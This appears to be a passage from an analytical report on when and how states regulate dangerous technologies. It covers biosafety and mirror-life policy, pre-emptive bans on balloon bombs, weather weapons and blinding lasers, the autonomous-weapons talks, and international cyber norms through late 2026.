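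Britain offers a partial test of outside control. In 1976 the government set up an advisory group that included trade unionists and representatives of the public, and from 1978 the law required laboratories to notify the authorities of their experiments, whoever paid for them. British rules then loosened on much the same timetable as American ones. Wright attributes much of this loosening, in both countries, to commercial pressure and fear of foreign competition, while its defenders attribute it to the evidence. Outside control did not produce a very different outcome for laboratory safety. Its main advantage was that it covered private laboratories, which in America were covered only in a few cities.

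### The fiftieth anniversary and mirror life

In February 2025, 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for four days to mark the anniversary, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. This time the organizers put biological weapons on the programme. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* lists them with risky pathogen research as one of five themes; the others include artificial intelligence and cells built from scratch. The participants drafted 27 short appeals, which they called entreaties, and Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes the published collection. Inf'OGM (2025), a French watchdog on genetically modified organisms, objected that the meeting, like the one in 1975, took place behind closed doors with participants the organizers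 had selected. The entreaties are not binding, and unlike in 1975, no funding agency was ready to turn the meeting's conclusions into rules.

The closest modern parallel to the Berg letter is a warning about mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards such organisms, warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They argued that nobody should make mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe, and thought that building one would take at least a decade.

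Conditions for acting early on mirror bacteria are nearly ideal, because nobody has made one, no army is known to want one, and no company depends on one. NTI (2025), an American organization that works on nuclear and biological risks, convened a meeting in Amsterdam in 2025 where experts discussed safeguards. But no country has yet passed a law against making mirror organisms, and scientists disagree about whether a ban is premature, since some of the early steps towards making them have medical uses. If governments wait until the danger is certain, they may have to regulate an organism that someone has already made.

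### American policy since May 2025

The United States has cut off federal money for making mirror organisms, as part of a wider change that began with a dispute over research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The Covid-19 pandemic sharpened this dispute, because some people believe the virus came from a laboratory, while others think the evidence points to animals. A new oversight policy that officials prepared in 2024 was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days and told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. NIH paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis.

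The office missed its deadline by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the draft and favours strict limits, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) forbids federal funding for work that would make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven listed ways and could seriously harm society. A new independent board must examine projects that come close to the ban. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy covers all pathogens, whereas earlier ones covered only those on a list.

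Many scientists were unhappy with the new US rules on pathogen research. The SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules thought the vague wording would cause confusion. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long called for stricter oversight, said the rules could be too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought they were meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

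Security officials have a much larger role than they did in 1976. The policy describes the research as a risk to national security and bans federal funding for work in "countries of concern". The Director of National Intelligence helps to decide which foreign institutions are off limits, and intelligence agencies may give the review board information. The board is supposed to decide ordinary cases within 90 days and those critical to national security within 30. Some specialists would go further. A reading list from CGSR (2026), the security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, summarizes Robert Kadlec's argument that governments should treat opaque, state-linked biological research as a security problem as well as a medical one. It also includes a reply to such alarm by Glenn Cross and Seth Carus, who argue that advances in biotechnology do not automatically lead states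 to start weapons programmes.

So treating biology as a security matter has produced stricter rules for civilian laboratories, which the usual claim about timing does not predict. But the rules still cannot stop privately funded work, and the policy's drafters concede that doing so will take a new law. Universities that receive federal money must now report such work, but a company that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures.

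The system was still incomplete in late November 2026. Agencies had until 17 November to explain how they would apply the policy, and a week later Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* still listed the flagged projects as paused. NIH is also replacing the 1976 guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) extends them from recombinant DNA to all biological hazards in medical research, with less paperwork for low-risk work. It also asks for ideas on "encouraging voluntary compliance" at institutions that receive no NIH funds. Congress failed to solve that problem in 1977.

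### The Convention's next five days

The Convention has nearly 190 members and a support office with a handful of staff. In 2022 its members broke the long deadlock by setting up a working group on ways to strengthen the Convention, including verification. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the group had provisionally agreed 93.5% of its draft text by the end of August 2026. Although the United States and Iran were at war that spring, their delegates in Geneva jointly asked for more time to consider one proposal, and members agreed on the passage that afternoon.

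Delegates have to agree on the remaining text at a final session, which the United Nations' *Session Program* schedules for 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to talk privately about moving the work to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons.

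A full agreement would create one body to advise members on new science and another to help them with peaceful biology. It would also set out what future talks on verification might cover, but it would still not provide for inspectors.

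## Weapons banned before they were widely used

Armies usually take an interest in a weapon long before diplomats do, so most weapons bans come after the technology has become a security matter. But decades can pass between an army's first interest in a weapon and its issuing a working version to troops. States have sometimes used that time to agree on a pre-emptive ban, which prohibits a weapon before it is widely deployed or used. The ban on bombs in orbit was one. Bans on three other kinds of weapon had very different results.

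| Weapon | First military interest | Ban | State of the weapon at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs dropped from balloons | 1794 | 1899, renewed in 1907 | One army had tried it, with little effect | Bombing from aircraft from 1911 |
| Weather and other environmental weapons | 1947 | 1977 | One state had seeded clouds in a war | No known violation |
| Lasers designed to blind | About 1960 | 1995 | Several armies had lasers in development | No known use in combat |

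### Bombs from balloons

The French army formed a balloon company in 1794 to watch enemy movements. In 1849 Austrian forces besieging Venice launched unmanned balloons carrying bombs on timed fuses, which did little damage. When governments met at The Hague in 1899 to discuss the laws of war, several armies had balloon units but none had a useful bomber.

The delegates first favoured a permanent ban on dropping explosives from the air. William Crozier, an American army captain, persuaded them to limit it to five years. He argued that a balloon nobody could steer would drop its bombs on civilians at random, but that a better machine might one day strike at a decisive point and shorten a war. The delegates therefore gave up a weapon they knew to be poor, but remained free to use a better one after the ban expired.

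The declaration covered balloons and "similar" new methods, and it lapsed in 1905. By then the first Zeppelin airship and the Wright brothers' aeroplane had flown. A second Hague conference renewed the ban in 1907 until the end of a third conference. The First World War prevented that conference from meeting, so the declaration is technically still in force. But Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, notes that France, Germany, Japan and Russia joined the first declaration but did not ratify the second. The ban also ceased to apply in any war that a non-member joined. An Italian pilot dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911, and German air raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War. Later law mostly allowed aircraft and tried to limit what they could attack.

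Another 1899 declaration, which Germany joined, banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poison gas. No major army had many of them at the time. In April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops released chlorine from cylinders, which were not projectiles. Both sides later fired huge numbers of gas shells.

### Rain over the Ho Chi Minh Trail

In 1946 American researchers discovered that they could make some clouds release snow or rain by scattering dry ice into them, and by 1947 the US armed forces were sponsoring the work. From 1967 to 1972 American aircraft flew about 2,600 cloud-seeding missions over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route through Laos, to lengthen the rainy season and turn the roads to mud. Military intelligence estimated that rainfall rose by up to 30% in some places, but nobody could confirm it.

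Journalists exposed the secret programme in 1971 and 1972, and the US Senate called for a treaty in 1973. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1975, and the Environmental Modification Convention opened for signature in May 1977. Members promise not to use techniques that deliberately manipulate natural processes for hostile purposes if the effects on another member are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The negotiators took widespread to mean several hundred square kilometres, long-lasting to mean months or about a season, and severe to mean serious disruption or harm to people or the economy. The convention allows research and hostile uses with smaller effects, and it has no inspectors.

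No state is known to have violated the convention, but this is weak evidence that it restrained anyone. Cloud seeding had shown little military value, and the more frightening weapons the negotiators discussed, such as artificial earthquakes, did not exist. Only these hypothetical weapons were banned before anyone had used them. One side had already used cloud seeding in a war, and the exposure of that use did much to create the demand for a treaty.

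### Lasers designed to blind

The American military was funding laser research before the first laser worked in 1960, and soldiers soon used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Lasers used for either purpose can also injure eyes. In the 1970s Sweden proposed a ban on blinding lasers during the negotiations for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980, a framework treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons. Other states rejected the proposal. According to Watts, they disagreed about whether blinding a soldier caused unnecessary suffering, and they feared that a ban would extend to the lasers they already relied on.

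The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, revived the idea. Between 1989 and 1991 it held four meetings of military, legal and medical experts. According to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, these meetings turned the discussion towards the weapon's spread. Blinding lasers would be light and easy to carry, and the ICRC later said they would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. The experts expected criminals and terrorists to get them, and thought rich countries would be the only owners for at most 20 or 30 years. This prospect helped persuade armies that they would be better off if nobody had blinding lasers than if everybody did. The ICRC also ran a public campaign using photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

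The United States was the main obstacle. The US Army reportedly had at least ten laser weapons in development in 1995, though Watts thinks most were meant to disable gunsights and other optical equipment. On 1 September 1995 Defense Secretary William Perry reversed American policy, saying the United States would not use lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and would support negotiations to ban them. Later that month the CCW's first review conference opened in Vienna, and on 13 October it adopted the protocol.

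The protocol follows the line Perry had drawn. Members may not use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", whether blinding is the weapon's only purpose in combat or one of several. Each part of this definition leaves something out:

- "Specifically designed" leaves out lasers built for another purpose. Members must take all feasible precautions against blinding people with them, but blindness as a side effect of legitimate use is not a violation.
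- "Permanent" leaves out dazzlers, which overwhelm the eye for a short time. The protocol counts a loss of sight as permanent blindness only if it is incurable and leaves the victim with vision worse than 20/200, roughly the common legal standard for blindness.
- "Unenhanced vision" means the naked eye, or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. It leaves out soldiers looking through binoculars or a telescopic sight.

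The protocol does not forbid members to develop or make the weapons, and it has no inspectors either.

A critic writing for Just Security mocks the rule because it lets an army kill a soldier with a laser but not blind one. The ICRC answers that blindness, unlike other injuries, leaves people severely disabled and almost wholly dependent on others. The critic calls this an outdated view of disabled people. The critic has a point about the moral logic, but armies accepted the rule largely because it was so narrow.

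The ban on permanently blinding lasers has also held. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, Crootof (2015) calls it by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon and reports that no member has violated it and no state has used these lasers in war.

### Why the laser ban held and the balloon ban did not

Both bans came long after militaries first took an interest in the weapons but before armies had a working version in general service, so timing cannot explain why one ban failed and the other lasted. Watts looks for the explanation in the weapons themselves, comparing centuries of attempts at regulation using six traits: how effective a weapon is, how novel, how widely deployed, whether doctors can treat its wounds, how far it would upset the military order, and how notorious it is with the public.

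Effectiveness matters most in his account, especially the ability to hit targets that were previously out of reach. Aircraft could fly over an army and attack the cities behind it, which no other weapon of 1907 could do nearly as well. States rejected limits on aircraft and submarines throughout the century for this reason. A blinding laser reaches only what its operator can see, and a rifle can usually hit the same target. Crootof adds that armies had a direct substitute, because dazzlers like those American troops later used in Iraq can often do the same job without permanent harm.

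The definitions also differed. Governments in 1995 knew exactly what they were giving up, because doctors and engineers understood what a blinding laser does to an eye. The 1899 promise also covered "similar" methods that nobody had yet invented, and several governments declined to renew it when the aeroplane arrived. Public revulsion probably helped the laser ban, since no treatment could restore the victims' sight, but it cannot have been decisive, because people were also horrified by the bombing of cities.

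This supports the suspicion that states agree to early bans mainly on weapons they do not much want. Watts concedes that the link between a weapon not yet being in service and states' willingness to ban it is "undoubtedly tenuous", partly because states seldom deploy weapons that plainly break existing law. In such cases, the weapon's illegality explains both why states had not deployed it and why they agreed to ban it.

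The history of landmines suggests that timing still mattered for lasers. Both are cheap weapons that an infantryman can use, and both leave disabled survivors. But armies had laid millions of mines before campaigners began pressing for limits around 1970, and a treaty banning anti-personnel mines came only in 1997. The United States, Russia and China have never joined it, although all three are members of the laser protocol. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, left the mine treaty in 2025 and 2026. The comparison is imperfect because a minefield has more military value than a blinding laser. Even so, removing blinding lasers from armies that had trained with them for decades would surely have been harder than stopping them in 1995.

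### Autonomous weapons and the wrong precedent

The same convention has discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, for more than twelve years. They were a military matter before the talks began, and whether a ban would still be pre-emptive depends on how they are defined. In 2015 Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet. *The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof, 2015) proposed defining them by their ability to select and attack targets independently, using information they gather and limits programmed in advance. Under that definition, some were already in service. Warships have carried guns that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles since about 1980.

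Human Rights Watch offered the 1995 protocol banning blinding lasers as the model for a ban on autonomous weapons. It argued that opponents had raised similar objections in both debates, such as that existing law was enough and that a ban would damage legitimate technology, and that states had overcome these objections in 1995. It accepted that autonomous weapons, unlike blinding lasers, might revolutionize war, but thought this made a ban more urgent.

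Crootof replied that the same difference makes a ban less likely. She combined her own study of past bans with Watts's and listed twelve conditions that help a ban succeed. Autonomous weapons clearly met only one, an active public campaign. They can work where a human could not survive or react in time, so they have no good substitute. Nobody agrees on where automatic defences end and "fully" autonomous weapons begin, and violations would be hard to detect because autonomy is hidden inside the machine. Her argument is more convincing than the one it answers, because a weapon's danger is a reason to want a ban but not a reason for a government that expects to gain from the weapon to accept one.

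Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, also expected states to resist, though for a slightly different reason. He thought they would be reluctant to agree early because they did not know how effective the weapons would be. This is a problem for the general case for acting early, which assumes states will accept limits more readily before they know what a technology can do. Crozier's five-year limit in 1899 shows the opposite reaction, since a government that did not know what a weapon might become refused to give it up permanently.

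*How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) compares the campaign against killer robots with those against blinding lasers and landmines, and concludes that it borrowed a strategy that did not fit. A treaty can ban blinding lasers because they are a distinct kind of object, but many different weapons can have autonomy, from a drone to a ship's gun, so there is no category to ban. The paper instead recommends a rule requiring meaningful human control over the critical steps in choosing and attacking a target.

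Their proposal largely solves the problem of definition, and many governments now support something like it. The United States and China have also issued a statement on human involvement in military AI decisions. Checking compliance would still be difficult, because a software change can make a drone that waits for an operator's approval attack without it. The laser protocol survived without inspectors because few states wanted to cheat, and nobody can assume the same about autonomous weapons.

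### From the first talks to November 2026

CCW members held their first informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons in May 2014. They had held three by the time they were due to decide on the next step (Sauer 2016, *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*). They then set up a formal expert group, which began work in 2017. At the next review conference, in 2021, members promised only to "intensify" their efforts, and the ICRC called the result a missed opportunity. Pressure grew in late 2023, when 164 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. Members then told the expert group to draft the elements of an agreement in time for the review conference of November 2026.

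The weapons were changing faster than the text. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that armed forces had used AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. The group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, warned that if you wait, "you're too late". In August the UN secretary-general and the ICRC president said a race towards greater autonomy was "already well underway", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

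Every CCW decision needs consensus, so in practice each of the 128 members has a veto. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that, by one campaign group's count, 98 states supported a binding agreement or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covered autonomous weapons.

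Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed through the conference's last night. He favours a treaty and blames both governments. Early in the week, most members backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon it had become a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain, and later "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, the draft still included a commitment to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by 3:30 a.m.

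The expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a significant step forward, since the consensus rule made a treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that members had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The group does have a firmer task than before, but the United States and Russia can each still block any binding result.

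Løvold thinks that supporters of a treaty will now have to pursue it elsewhere. Campaigners and sympathetic governments did this with landmines after the CCW failed to agree on a ban in 1996, and they had their own treaty the next year. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a standard and stigmatize breaking it, but it would probably begin without the two governments that blocked the mandate in Geneva.

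## Cyber operations and the norms written after states were already attacking

States broke into one another's computers for decades before they agreed on rules for doing so, so cyber operations are a good test of what late rules can do. Computer scientists moved faster than diplomats, and by the end of 1988 they had an emergency team to help the owners of computers under attack, although the Pentagon founded it.

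### When computers became a security matter

The internet grew out of ARPANET, an unclassified network that let researchers share computers. The Pentagon's research agency set it up in the late 1960s, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. In 1967 Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, warned that people who could reach a shared computer might also reach secrets stored on it. According to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016), ARPANET's builders asked to be spared security requirements because getting the network to work was hard enough. By Collingridge's reasoning, this was the easiest time to build in protection, but the builders had no attack to point to as a reason for it.

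Security agencies gained formal authority in 1984. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) retells Kaplan's story of how this began. President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether it could really happen. The chairman reported back that the problem was much worse than the president thought. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) then put the defense secretary in charge of protecting sensitive government systems and gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying service, the power to approve all security standards for them.

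Congress soon took some of this power back with the Computer Security Act of 1987. According to a page on the act by EPIC, an American privacy group, the law returned responsibility for unclassified civilian systems to the government's civilian standards institute, now called NIST, and limited the NSA to technical help. In 1989 the two agencies signed a memorandum that, in EPIC's view, tried to restore the NSA's authority.

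Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, describe cyber security as "computer security" plus securitization. People who speak of cyber security connect the bugs and intruders that worry computer scientists to the survival of the state. Officials warn that a single attack could bring down power, banks and armed forces together, although nothing of the kind has happened. They make the warning believable by linking it to familiar troubles such as credit card fraud, which also presents every careless computer user as a danger to the country. They leave the details to technical experts, whose authority makes political choices look neutral. Hansen and Nissenbaum call this reliance on experts technification and warn against mistaking it for desecuritization, because an issue left to experts has not returned to public debate.

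The Copenhagen School's 1998 book dismissed the subject, treating the Pentagon's warnings about hacking as an attempt at securitization that had no wider effects. Hansen and Nissenbaum think later institutions proved this wrong, citing the American national strategy of 2003 and the response to the 2007 attacks on Estonia.

Those attacks followed the Estonian government's decision to move a Soviet war memorial out of central Tallinn. Floods of traffic from hijacked computers knocked out the websites of the president, parliament, news media and the two largest banks. Newspapers called them the first war in cyberspace, and Estonian ministers blamed Russia, but nobody produced widely accepted proof that the Russian government was responsible. NATO adopted a cyber defence policy and supported a new research centre in Tallinn, but did not treat the attacks as an armed attack on a member.

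In May 2010 the United States opened Cyber Command, a military headquarters led by the director of the NSA. The next month a Belarusian security company discovered Stuxnet, a program that had sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Journalists have traced it to a joint American and Israeli operation that began around 2006, but neither government has confirmed this. Iran and many other countries then expanded their cyber forces, so by the early 2010s cyber operations met all three markers of a security matter.

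### The emergency teams

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. It slowed so many machines that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away, according to the Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security*. Six days later, the two scientists who led the response at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, proposed a permanent team. The Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, opened at Carnegie Mellon University on 14 November.

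CERT collected reports of flaws and break-ins, found people who could fix them, and warned everyone else. DARPA (1988) presented it as a service for researchers and a prototype for other teams. But its host was a centre that the Pentagon sponsored to bring new software into defence systems, so the military had founded a team that served civilians. CERT came four years after Reagan's directive and was early only compared with destructive attacks between states.

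Its founders expected many such teams because, as one later said of having a single team for everybody, "Nobody would trust that team sufficiently." In 1990 the teams formed a worldwide forum, FIRST, which now has several hundred members. They can share the address of a hijacked server or a fix for a flaw without agreeing on who is behind an attack. In this respect, the technification that worries Hansen and Nissenbaum is useful.

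Most response teams have no power to give orders, so they barely count as safety institutions. They have lasted, but rivalry between states has cut some teams off from others. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods or knowledge to foreigners. It suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine.

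### How encryption stopped being a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. Until 1996 American law listed strong encryption software as a munition. To export it, a company needed a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the NSA. The aim was to keep foreign messages readable. From 1992 companies could get quick approval for ordinary software, but only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits.

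In 1998, American companies were selling 128-bit encryption at home and 40-bit encryption abroad. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each additional bit doubles the number. That year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys a second. It found a 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's standard, in 56 hours. The machine could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds, but would have needed about 10²⁰ years to try every 128-bit key.

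Programmers, civil liberties groups and the software industry fought the controls. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, gave away a strong encryption program called PGP, and prosecutors investigated him for three years after it spread abroad. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish a cipher, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that computer code is protected speech. Software companies complained that they were losing customers to foreign competitors whose governments had no such controls.

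In 1993 the government offered the Clipper chip as a compromise. It provided strong encryption but left copies of the keys with federal agencies. EPIC traces the chip to a working group that the NSA and NIST had set up under their 1989 memorandum. Few people wanted it, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while disabling the government's access.

President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996, and from January 2000 companies could export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review. The controls had not kept strong encryption from foreigners, who could write it themselves or download it. Online shopping needed strong encryption, and more than half of the House of Representatives had backed a bill to relax the export controls.

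This is a case of desecuritization, since decisions about encryption moved from the NSA's reviewers to courts, companies and Congress. It happened because a large industry and millions of users wanted the technology for reasons unrelated to war. The return to ordinary politics was incomplete, though. Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described a secret NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption or get around it. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make many web servers use the old export-grade keys, so a rule written for national security was still making Americans less safe 15 years after its repeal. The episode also involved removing a control, which is easier than getting rivals to accept one.

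### What the UN groups agreed

Russia brought the subject to the United Nations in 1998 with a resolution on information security, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote. American officials suspected that Moscow wanted to limit a field in which the United States led. At the time, American investigators were tracking a long series of break-ins at military computers that appeared to come from Russia. Western governments also took security to mean protecting networks, while Russia and China took it to include keeping out foreign information that might threaten their governments.

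Most of the work then went to small groups of government experts who had to agree on every word.

| Year | Body | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | First expert group | No agreement |
| 2010 | Second expert group | A short report recommending more talks |
| 2013 | Third expert group | International law applies to what states do in cyberspace |
| 2015 | Fourth expert group | Eleven voluntary norms |
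| 2017 | Fifth expert group | No agreement |
| 2021 | Sixth expert group, and a working group open to all UN members | Two reports that confirm the norms, with guidance on applying them |
| 2025 | Second open working group | A final report in July that sets up a permanent mechanism |

The 2013 finding established that international law applies in cyberspace, but did not settle what the law forbids. Governments still disagree, for example, about whether a break-in that damages nothing violates another state's sovereignty. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) counts only 37 states that have published their own reading of the law.

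Most of the eleven norms concern cooperation, such as helping a state whose hospitals or power plants are under attack, or reporting software flaws. A few restrict what states do. Under these, governments should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations. They also should not harm another country's computer emergency response teams or use their own teams to attack, which gives the teams a protection similar to that of medics in war.

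Under the most important norm, states should not conduct or support activity that breaches international law and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its service to the public. The norm does not clearly cover a state that breaks into a power company's network and keeps its access for later use. It also does not forbid spying, which every government that negotiated it was doing.

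The talks broke down in June 2017 over whether to say explicitly that the right of self-defence and the laws of war apply in cyberspace. The United States wanted this in the text. Cuba's expert objected that it would legitimize military action there, and Russia and China reportedly took the same side. In 2018 the General Assembly approved two processes, one proposed by Russia and one by the United States. Both ended in agreement in 2021, which shows that rivals could still negotiate a text, though the agreements mostly repeated what they had said in 2015.

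### Two treaties on cybercrime

Governments have accepted binding rules on crime more readily than on their own operations. The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, has about 80 members. They must outlaw computer break-ins and computer fraud, preserve evidence for each other, and staff a contact point around the clock. Russia refused to join, objecting to a clause that lets police obtain data stored in another country without asking that country's government, as long as whoever has the right to disclose the data consents.

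Russia campaigned for a UN treaty instead, and the General Assembly adopted one in December 2024. About 70 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. The treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Members would have to help one another collect electronic evidence for any crime that carries a sentence of at least four years. Human rights groups and technology companies fear that governments will use this provision against critics and researchers who look for security flaws.

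Both treaties cover criminals but not military or intelligence hackers. Even against criminals, they depend on the cooperation of the government where the suspects live. In January 2022, at the request of the United States, Russia arrested alleged members of REvil, a gang that locked victims' files and demanded ransom. That cooperation ended when Russia invaded Ukraine a month later.

### The Obama–Xi agreement

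The best-measured test of a rule written after attacks had begun is an agreement on spying on companies. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to help its own firms. The agreement did not cover spying for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*, they also promised to answer each other's requests for help promptly and to hold a high-level meeting twice a year to review those answers.

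Nine months later many people thought the agreement was working. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) cited a 90% fall over two years in break-ins by groups based in China. The figure came from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, which had followed 72 suspected Chinese groups since early 2013 and counted 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them in the United States. As Lawfare reads the report's chart, the number of break-ins active in a month fell from between 60 and 70 in 2014 to under 10 from the autumn of 2015.

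But the decline in detected Chinese operations began in mid-2014, more than a year before the presidents met. FireEye gives other causes for it. Xi was reorganizing the armed forces and punishing officers who used state resources for private business. Security companies had published detailed evidence of Chinese operations. The United States indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014 and made it known just before the 2015 summit that sanctions were coming. Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, warned that the report did not prove the deal was working. The data also leave out any group that kept operating but got better at hiding.

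The spying came back. In November 2018, during the trade war between the United States and China, a senior NSA official, Rob Joyce, said that China was violating the agreement. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with stealing secrets from dozens of companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security.

The timing suggests that pressure did more than the promise. The promise may have helped a little, by giving Xi a way to avoid sanctions without admitting anything and by giving Washington a standard to cite in later complaints. It was also a rule about purpose, like the one the American consultants of 1946 rejected for nuclear reactors. FireEye often saw groups steal navigation technology, for instance, which could serve an aircraft manufacturer or an air force, and outsiders could not tell which without seeing how the thieves used it.

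### NotPetya and the power grids

In the summer of 2015, Russia's expert agreed to new norms that included one on critical infrastructure. On 23 December, the day the General Assembly called on states to be guided by the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

NotPetya appeared on 27 June 2017, four days after the UN experts' last meeting ended. The attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. It spread within hours to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk, which had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. The White House put the total damage at $10 billion. NotPetya destroyed data wherever it spread, unlike Stuxnet, which was designed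 to cause damage only where it found the equipment used at Natanz.

The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military for the 2017 NotPetya attack in February 2018, and the European Union imposed sanctions on the unit responsible in 2020. Russia denies involvement. Russian operations continued, and an attack on the satellite company Viasat disrupted communications in Ukraine an hour before Russia invaded in February 2022. In December 2025, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats homes for almost half a million people. Poland's computer emergency response team published a detailed account of the attack, and Polish officials blamed Russia.

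In February 2024 American agencies said that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had been inside the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications companies, in some cases for at least five years. They concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. China denies this. Even if the agencies are right, China may not have broken the 2015 norm, because the group has not yet damaged anything.

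The norms have clearly changed how governments respond to cyberattacks. They give countries that were not attacked a shared reason to join in blaming the attacker, as many did after NotPetya. No cyberattack has yet caused mass deaths, despite thirty years of warnings, but fear of military retaliation explains that restraint at least as well as the norms do, and states have shown little restraint in less severe attacks.

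### Why nobody can count cyber weapons

Arms control treaties usually rely on counting weapons, and a missile still works after an inspector has seen it. Many cyber weapons lose much of their value once they are shown, because they depend on a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. An inspector who sees the flaw can have it repaired or take it home for their own government to use.

Even an honest state could not be sure its own declaration was accurate, because software can be copied without removing the original. The NSA built a hacking tool called EternalBlue and kept it secret, but somebody stole it, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. North Korean hackers used it in May in an attack that disrupted British hospitals, and the Russian military used it in June to help spread NotPetya.

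Spying makes inspection even harder. A hacker who wants to read a power company's email and one who wants to shut down its turbines begin the same way, and may leave the same traces until the last step. No major government will give up electronic spying, so none can promise to stay out of foreign networks.

Checking can therefore cover only what states do, and only afterwards, by tracing an attack to its source. Governments have become better at this. Nobody proved who attacked Estonia, but Western governments blamed Russia for NotPetya in under eight months and for the attack on Viasat in under three. Tracing alone is not enough to deter an attacker, though. In the earlier worked example, a state caught cheating lost out because its rival went back to racing. No state had stopped its cyber operations, so none could threaten to resume them, and the threat had to come from outside the agreement,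 as it did in 2015 with American sanctions.

### The permanent mechanism

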